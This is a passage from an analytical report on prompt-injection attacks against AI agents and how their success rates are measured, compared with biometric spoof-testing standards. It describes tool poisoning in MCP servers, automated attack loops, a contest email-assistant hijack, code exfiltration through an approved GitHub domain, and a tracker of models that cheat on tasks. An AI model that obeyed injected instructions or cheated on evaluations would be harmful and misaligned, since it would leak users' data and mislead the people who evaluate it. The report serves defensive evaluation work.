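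Attackers can also reach agents through software add-ons. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* (2026) describes a study in which the vendor Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October, including MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools and data. Of the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22 percent contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. Ox also reports that 82 percent were malicious in the first version it saw, so a scanner that looks for suspicious changes would have had no clean version to compare them with.

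### Reputable websites with hostile text

Browsers stop many phishing attacks by looking up a website's reputation. Eric Lawrence works on SmartScreen, Microsoft's service for this, and people often ask him whether it could protect agents too. He writes on his blog, text/plain, that it should and does, but calls this protection "wildly insufficient". SmartScreen blocks known phishing, malware and technical-support scam sites, and he thinks it very unlikely that it would detect a site that attacks agents through prompt injection.

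Allowing only reputable sites wouldn't solve the problem either. SmartScreen keeps a list of busy websites that are unlikely to pose the threats it handles, but it has no list of trustworthy ones. Even a well-run site may display comments, advertisements and text from elsewhere. Some of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in job postings and comments written by outsiders. Blocking a whole jobs website because one posting contains an injection would cut the agent off from thousands of honest postings.

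A destination's reputation can also mislead a defense. In a Mandiant security test described by Help Net Security, testers got a company's internal assistant to copy private code to an account they controlled on GitHub, a popular site for sharing code. The company's controls allowed the transfer because GitHub was an approved domain.

### OpenAI's simulated attacks

OpenAI generates many of the attacks it learns from. Its automated attacker, the language model that produced the resignation letter, works in a loop:

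1. The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator predicts how the Atlas agent would respond and returns the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses this to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before choosing a final version.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against the attacks that succeed, and looks for improvements to its monitoring and other safeguards.
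5. It delivers the new version to Atlas users.

This avoids the problem of finding labels, because OpenAI can compare what the attacker wanted with what the agent did, without anyone losing a document first. OpenAI reports that the attacker found strategies absent from both its human testing and outside reports, and could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. OpenAI can also feed attacks it sees in real use into the loop. Google describes its protection for Gmail and its other office products as continuous, and Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem to solve once and leave behind.

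OpenAI says it is finding new attack strategies before they appear in the wild. That may be true, but it is hard to check because people can see little of what attackers are doing, and an attack that nobody has reported may already be in use.

Automated attack tools can also find many versions of the same trick. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (2026) describes an experiment with two of these tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both attacked the same small model on 560 tasks, and researchers then trained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks.

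| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks hijacked before retraining | 69% | 33% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Tasks hijacked after retraining, under the worst of three new attacks | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

In three of the researchers' four setups, the tool that found more attacks produced the weaker defense. They think the tools kept reusing a trick that worked, such as telling the agent that it had already finished the user's task. Both tools rewarded variety, but they measured it by wording, which a tool can change by adding irrelevant text. The final test covered only 40 tasks, chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the size of the gap between the defenses is uncertain.

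PIPETTE, the researchers' system, rewards the attacker for finding a new technique. Standard injections succeeded less than half a percent of the time on average against two small models trained with it, but an attacker who revised each injection about 250 times hijacked up to 10 percent of 40 difficult tasks. OpenAI has not published a comparable test, so outsiders can't tell how varied the company's attacks are.

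### A contest in two rounds

People can produce more varied attacks than a single automated attacker. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to hijack a simulated email assistant. Participants wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a message to a particular address. The organizers could label every attempt immediately by checking whether the assistant tried to send the right text to that address.

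The first round ran from December 2024 to February 2025. The organizers then strengthened the defenses and opened a second round in March. They also blocked close paraphrases of the first round's attacks, so participants had to find new ones. Afterwards, the researchers ran several detectors on the attacks from both rounds that had made the assistant try to send an email.

| Detector | Caught in first-round attacks | Caught in second-round attacks |
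|---|---|---|
| Original text classifier | 60% | 43% |
| Updated text classifier | 68% | 49% |
| Separate language model asked to spot injections | 99% | 97% |
| TaskTracker, using Microsoft's Phi-4 model | 88% | nearly 100% |

The update improved the text classifier by about seven percentage points on the first round's attacks, but the updated classifier caught 19 points fewer of the second round's, so its operators were behind the attackers even after learning from the first round. The other two detectors did much better. One of them, TaskTracker, looks at how a model's internal activity changes after it reads the email, instead of judging the email's wording alone. In the second round, nobody beat all the defenses combined when the assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

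Abdelnabi and colleagues caution that they changed several defenses at once, so they can't tell which change helped. The contest also covered a narrow task, and participants received immediate feedback and faced no penalty for failing. A vendor facing real attackers would not get hundreds of thousands of labeled attempts.

The collected attacks remain useful for testing other models. They succeeded 22.8 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model that had failed at most 0.2 percent of the time on earlier agent benchmarks. The researchers also had a newer model, GPT-5.4, write 500 attacks based on techniques from the second round. Ten worked against GPT-5.2, and 90 against the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Since the data is public, attackers can also use it to generate new attacks.

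### Months from report to fix

OpenAI calls its process a "rapid response loop", but it has not published how long it takes to go from discovering an attack to releasing a retrained agent. Some other fixes have taken months. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak about four months after researchers built a working attack and reported it, and OpenAI took roughly two months to fix ShadowLeak. The organizers of LLMail-Inject left 38 days between their two rounds, though they had no need to move quickly.

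These delays might be shorter if an attack were already harming users, but they are long compared with a phishing campaign. An attack that hijacked 50 assistants an hour would reach 1,050 in 21 hours and about 72,000 in two months. A vendor that can update every user at once still can't start on a fix until somebody notices the attack.

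## Biometric spoof tests and how to report attack success

When a fix takes months, users are exposed in the meantime, so anyone choosing an agent needs to know how often attacks on it succeed. AI companies publish success rates, but they use different attackers, count different things and don't always test with the safeguards that customers get. Makers of fingerprint and face sensors have a shared standard that specifies how laboratories should attack a sensor and report the result.

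### Fake fingers and real ones

In a presentation attack, someone shows a sensor a fake, such as a printed photo, a mask or a finger cast in gelatin. Schuckers (2026), in *Challenges in Biometrics*, separates two decisions that a system has to make, whether the sample matches the one on file and whether it comes from a live person. If the second check works, a thief gains nothing from a copy of the owner's fingerprint, so the fingerprint doesn't have to stay secret the way a password or a randomized memory address does.

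The best-known accuracy figure, the false accept rate, measures how often a system accepts a stranger who presents his or her own finger or face. The Android Developers Blog (2018) notes that this rate describes random inputs and reveals little about how well a system resists an active attacker. Android allows its strongest class of sensor to accept up to one stranger in 50,000 and up to 7 percent of fakes, a rate 3,500 times as high.

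The international standard for these tests, ISO/IEC 30107-3, therefore has separate measures for attacks.

| Measure | What the laboratory counts |
|---|---|
| Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | Fakes of one type that the liveness check mistakes for a live person |
| Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) | Real users whom the liveness check mistakes for fakes |
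| Impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) | Fakes of one type that the whole system accepts as the owner |

APCER is a miss rate and BPCER is a false alarm rate. IAPAR is usually lower than APCER because a fake has to both pass the liveness check and match the owner. Suppose a liveness check misses 20 percent of gelatin fingers, and 30 percent of those copy the print well enough to match. The APCER is then 20 percent and the IAPAR is 6 percent. For an agent, the APCER would correspond to the miss rate of an injection classifier, and the IAPAR to how often the attacker gets the tax documents.

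### Why the average can mislead

Suppose a laboratory tries 14 types of fake on two face sensors, with these invented results.

| | Sensor A | Sensor B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts each of 13 types | 6% | 3% |
| Accepts the fourteenth type | 6% | 40% |
| Average of all types | 6% | 5.6% |
| Thief's chance in one try with the best type | 6% | 40% |
| Thief's chance within five tries | 27% | 92% |

Sensor B has the better average but is much easier to fool, because a thief who knows which type of fake works best will use it. The average matters only if thieves don't know. The last row assumes each try is independent. In practice, a fake that fails once may keep failing, and a good one may work every time.

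### Limits for each type of fake

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops ways to sign in without passwords, certifies biometric products. Its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) requires laboratories to test 14 types of fake on 15 people. Six are easy to make (Level A), and eight take more skill or time (Level B). For the sensors in phones and other sign-in devices, no type may succeed more than 15 percent of the time at the lower certification levels, or 7 percent at the higher ones.

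The rules are stricter for services that verify a customer remotely by comparing a selfie with an identity document. No type of fake may succeed more than 7 percent of the time, and the success rate across all fakes must be below 4 percent. Sensor A would meet the 7 percent limit but not the 4 percent one. Sensor B would fail at every level because of a single type of fake.

The vendor sets the sensor's threshold, which must stay fixed throughout the tests so that the sensor can't be strict when the laboratory presents fakes and lenient when real users try it. The sensor must reject fewer than 5 or 7 percent of real users' attempts, depending on the level, and the upper end of a confidence interval must meet that limit. The FIDO Alliance expects vendors to aim well below its limits so that they don't fail by bad luck.

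### What an Android sensor may unlock

Android sorts sensors into three classes by their spoof acceptance rate, its term for the share of fakes a sensor accepts. The class determines what the sensor can be used for.

| | Class 3 | Class 2 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fakes together | Up to 7% | 7–20% | 20–30% |
| Level A fakes | Up to 7% | Up to 20% | Up to 30% |
| Level B fakes | Up to 20% | Up to 30% | Up to 40% |
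| Any single type | Up to 40% | Up to 40% | Up to 40% |
| What the sensor can do | Unlock the phone and release cryptographic keys to apps | Unlock the phone and identify the user to apps, but not release keys | Unlock the phone |

To qualify for Class 2 or 3, a sensor must also send its data through a secure part of the phone. Otherwise, malware could bypass the sensor and supply a false image.

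These limits rely more on averages than the FIDO Alliance's do. Sensor B could qualify for Class 3 if the spoof type that fools it 40 percent of the time belonged to Level B, although Android strongly recommends a limit of 7 percent for every type.

The testers look for a sensor's weak points before they measure how often attacks succeed. For a face sensor, they hold the fake 20 to 80 centimeters away and move it up, down and sideways in steps of 10 degrees, noting where it unlocks the phone. They then carry out the measured attacks from the position that worked best. For fingerprints, the recommended materials include gelatin, latex paint and craft glue. The testers must at least lift a print from a surface, as a thief might, rather than rely on molds made with the owner's help.

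Measuring a sensor's attack success rate precisely requires many attempts. With ten people, a margin of error of five percentage points takes 385 attempts per person and about 32 hours of testing, while a margin of one point takes 9,595 attempts per person and about 800 hours. Android recommends the five-point margin, so a sensor that scores 7 percent could have a true rate between 2 and 12 percent. According to Consult Hyperion's *Biometric authentication vs AI threats*, independent laboratories have to carry out these tests.

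### Five tries and then a passcode

An acceptance rate of 7 percent looks high for a check that protects a bank account. If each try were independent, a thief would have a 30 percent chance of getting in within five tries and a 97 percent chance within 50. At an acceptance rate of 15 percent, the chance within five tries would be 56 percent.

Phones can tolerate such rates partly because they limit the number of tries. The FIDO Alliance gives the example of a device that allows five verifications and then requires a PIN, a password or another biometric. Remote face checks must stop after five attempts. Laboratories should turn these limits off while testing, so that the measured rate reflects the sensor alone. SecureIDNews' *Biometrics in Android P operating system graded on new measures of security* also describes a time limit, under which a phone with a weak sensor would require the PIN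 or a stronger biometric after four hours of inactivity.

The passcode helps because it fails for different reasons than the biometric check, so even a convincing gelatin finger is useless against it. The thief also needs the phone and a copy of the owner's finger or face, and has to succeed before the owner locks the phone remotely.

An email agent could have a similar limit. After its detector flags five injections in one inbox, the agent could be unable to send anything until the user restores that ability. But the detector can't count the injections it misses, and the attacker may have made most of their failed attempts on a private test account. The limit would also let anyone disable a stranger's agent by sending it five crude injections, much as an attacker can take a website offline if its server shuts down after a crash.

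### Several rates for one model

Published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 vary so much with the test that someone could truthfully quote 1.4 percent or 63 percent. In the Gray Swan results described earlier, attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt and 63 percent with a hundred. In a browser test from the same period, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each simulated environment. The attacker succeeded in 8.0 percent of attempts against the model alone and 1.4 percent with new safeguards.

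That 63 percent is far below the 99 percent that independent attempts would have produced. The correlation between attempts barely shows at ten attempts, where the measured rate was 33.6 percent and independent attempts would have produced 38 percent.

A simple model reproduces all three figures. Suppose attacks never succeed in 37 percent of the cases, and each attempt has a 7.5 percent chance of success in the other 63 percent. The average success rate is then 4.7 percent for one attempt, 34 percent after ten and 63 percent after a hundred. Other mixes of success rates would fit too, and a better attack might succeed in cases that resisted a hundred of these. But if the model is roughly right, the single-attempt average understates the risk in the vulnerable cases. An attacker would need about 13 attempts per success there, not the 21 that a 4.7 percent rate suggests.

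Attempts on later models have been correlated too. VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. If attempts were independent, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed at that rate, but the measured chance of at least one success was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

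### What the Opus 5 figures count

In the Gray Swan results, single attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time against Opus 4.5 and 0.2 percent of the time against Claude Opus 5, but these figures come from different benchmarks, so they don't show a 23-fold drop. Anthropic explains in the Opus 5 system card that it retired the older benchmark because Claude models were already scoring at or near the maximum. The replacement has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which the testers selected because they worked on many models. On the newer benchmark, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5.

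The comparison with other companies' models is also slightly uneven. The testers ran Claude models without added safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may have had some. Any such safeguards would favor Claude's competitors, so they can't explain Claude's lead.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 against attackers who had refined their attacks on the same scenarios. The table gives the results with extended reasoning on.

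| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, model alone | Scenarios broken, model alone | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Graphical computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Attacks on coding and computer use succeed at almost the same rate per attempt, but the underlying weaknesses are very different. In coding, attackers eventually broke about a third of the scenarios. In computer use, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where about 7.5 percent of attempts worked. That scenario is like the fourteenth fake in the two-sensor example.

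In the browser test without safeguards, 3.7 percent of attack attempts succeeded, and 8.5 percent of scenarios had at least one success. Within those scenarios, more than four in ten attempts succeeded. With the safeguards on, no attempts succeeded.

The attackers also differed. For coding, Gray Swan's automated tool had refined its attacks on earlier models, whereas for computer use it optimized them directly against the test cases. Professional testers carried out the browser attacks. Anthropic considers these conditions generous to the attacker, since a real attacker usually doesn't know the victim's setup and risks detection with every attempt. That reasoning is fair for attackers who don't know the setup, but less so for those who can rehearse on an account of the same product.

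A model's attack success rate and ranking can also change from one setting to another. Without safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45 percent of coding attempts and 29.7 percent of browser attempts, so a company that wants a browser agent would learn almost nothing from the coding result. Claude Sonnet 5 did better than every other model in the browser test, at 0.93 percent, but worse than Mythos 5 and Opus 5 in computer use.

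### How much zero out of 129 proves

No attack broke any of the 129 browser scenarios when Opus 5 had its strongest safeguards. The true rate could still be above zero. If attackers could break a share p of all similar scenarios, the chance of seeing no failures in 129 would be

(1 − p)^129.

This equals 5 percent when p is about 2.3 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the test therefore rules out rates above about 2.3 percent but not lower ones. Dividing three by the number of scenarios gives a quick approximation of this limit.

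Attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, as the results for the unprotected model show, so ten attempts on each of 129 scenarios provide much less evidence than 1,290 different scenarios would. Treating the attempts as independent would give a limit of 0.23 percent, which is lower than the evidence supports. To rule out a rate above 0.1 percent, a tester would need about 3,000 different scenarios without a failure.

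The limit also assumes similar scenarios and the same attacker. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) compares the commissioned test of Claude Code's auto mode, which found no successful attacks in 72 scenarios, with a later attack by Johann Rehberger that worked roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time on a small sample. Zero successes in 72 scenarios rules out success rates above about 4 percent, but only for attacks like those in the test.

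### Newer models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates it as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test the company reports, but warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. The smaller Haiku 5.5 nearly matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). Haiku did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly in graphical computer use. Most of these tests left out the safeguards that customers get.

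*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol has a robustness of 99.99 percent against direct injections, which the user types, and 97.13 percent against indirect ones. The second score implies a failure rate of 2.87 percent, close to the 3.1 percent success rate that Gray Swan's attackers achieved with one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol. A tougher set of attacks would lower any model's score, so the similar rates do not show that the newer model is only slightly better.

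Gray Swan publishes its own comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often attackers succeeded within 15 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 2.3 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.5 percent. Anthropic's models had slightly higher rates. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, 94.3 percent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both reports mention OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra only for a different test, which measures cheating on tasks.

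Gray Swan pays for these public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. It also works with the companies it tests, and developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model still got the worst prompt injection score. A difference as large as the one between 2.3 and 94.3 percent should remain under most changes of method, while the difference between 2.3 and 2.5 percent is probably meaningless.

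Even a low score depends on who is attacking. *FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, claims that its benchmark is the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's 2.5 percent success rate contradicts this, unless PromptArmor wrote its claim before Gray Swan's tracker came out. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the usual robustness evaluations, so OpenAI trained a stronger automated attacker to find the remaining weaknesses.

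### What a comparable standard would need

Most of the rules for biometric tests have a possible equivalent for agents.

| Biometric rule | Equivalent for agents |
|---|---|
| A separate limit for each type of fake | A separate limit for each type of injection, such as a false authorization in an email or a hidden command on a web page |
| Testers look for the weakest position first | An adaptive attacker whose knowledge, budget and number of attempts the report states |
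| Each test ends when the system accepts or rejects the fake | Each scenario ends when the attacker reaches the goal or runs out of attempts |
| The same threshold for fakes and real users | The same safeguards when testers measure attacks, false alarms and completed tasks |
| The upper end of the confidence interval must meet the limit for rejecting real users | The upper end must meet the limit for attacks, so zero of 129 counts as 2.3% |
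| Independent laboratories | Independent testers with access to the product that customers use |
| The class determines what the sensor may unlock | The result determines which tools the agent may use |

The last rule would make the measurements much more useful. An agent that did poorly would still be allowed to summarize documents, while one that did well could also send email or make payments. European law similarly lets payment companies with low fraud rates skip strong authentication.

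A large AI company could afford to meet such a standard. Suppose an agent could make payments only if testers were 95 percent confident that attackers could break fewer than 1 percent of scenarios for each type of injection. Testers would need to run about 300 scenarios per type without a single successful attack. With ten types and 200 attempts per scenario, that would take 600,000 runs. At ten cents each, the runs would cost $60,000, on top of the skilled work of designing 3,000 realistic scenarios. By comparison, the FIDO Alliance's face verification program requires at least 10,000 test verifications, according to Biometric Update.

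The closest existing effort may be the benchmark on which Opus 5 scored 2.0 percent. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several AI companies. It gives those companies a common set of attacks and a common unit of measurement. Neither the benchmark nor Gray Swan's tracker sets a pass mark, requires the same safeguards for every product or ties the result to what an agent is allowed to do.

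### New fakes and new wordings

Biometric standards can rely on a short list of fakes because the list changes slowly. The number of types of Level B fakes rose from six to eight in 2021, according to the revision history in FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2023). *Biometrics Requirements* (2024) added deepfake videos. A thief has a limited choice of materials and has to make a new fake for every victim.

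An attacker can write an unlimited number of injections and copy them for free. If a laboratory published its attacks, an AI company could train its model to resist those texts without making it much safer against others. The laboratory would have to keep some attacks secret and replace them regularly. Sorting attacks by technique instead of wording would make the list easier to manage, but attackers also find new techniques. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's Zico Kolter said that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for real instructions. Most of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested had looked strong until somebody designed attacks for them.

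Face recognition has a similar difficulty with attacks that don't involve a physical object. An attacker can bypass the camera and feed a deepfake directly into the software. The FIDO Alliance treats this separately from masks and photos and calls it an injection attack, although it has nothing to do with language models. Android also says its face tests don't cover patterns of light that might fool a sensor without resembling the owner, and it plans to revise the tests if such attacks prove effective.

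AI models also change faster than fingerprint sensors. A phone keeps the same sensor for years, whereas Anthropic replaced Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 within about two months. A certificate for an agent would therefore have to name the model version, the safeguards and the set of attacks, and expire when any of them changed substantially. According to Schneier on Security, preventing prompt injection in general is impossible, but blocking it in specific cases is improving rapidly. A certificate could cover those cases, as long as buyers did not read it as a limit on how often all future attacks would succeed.
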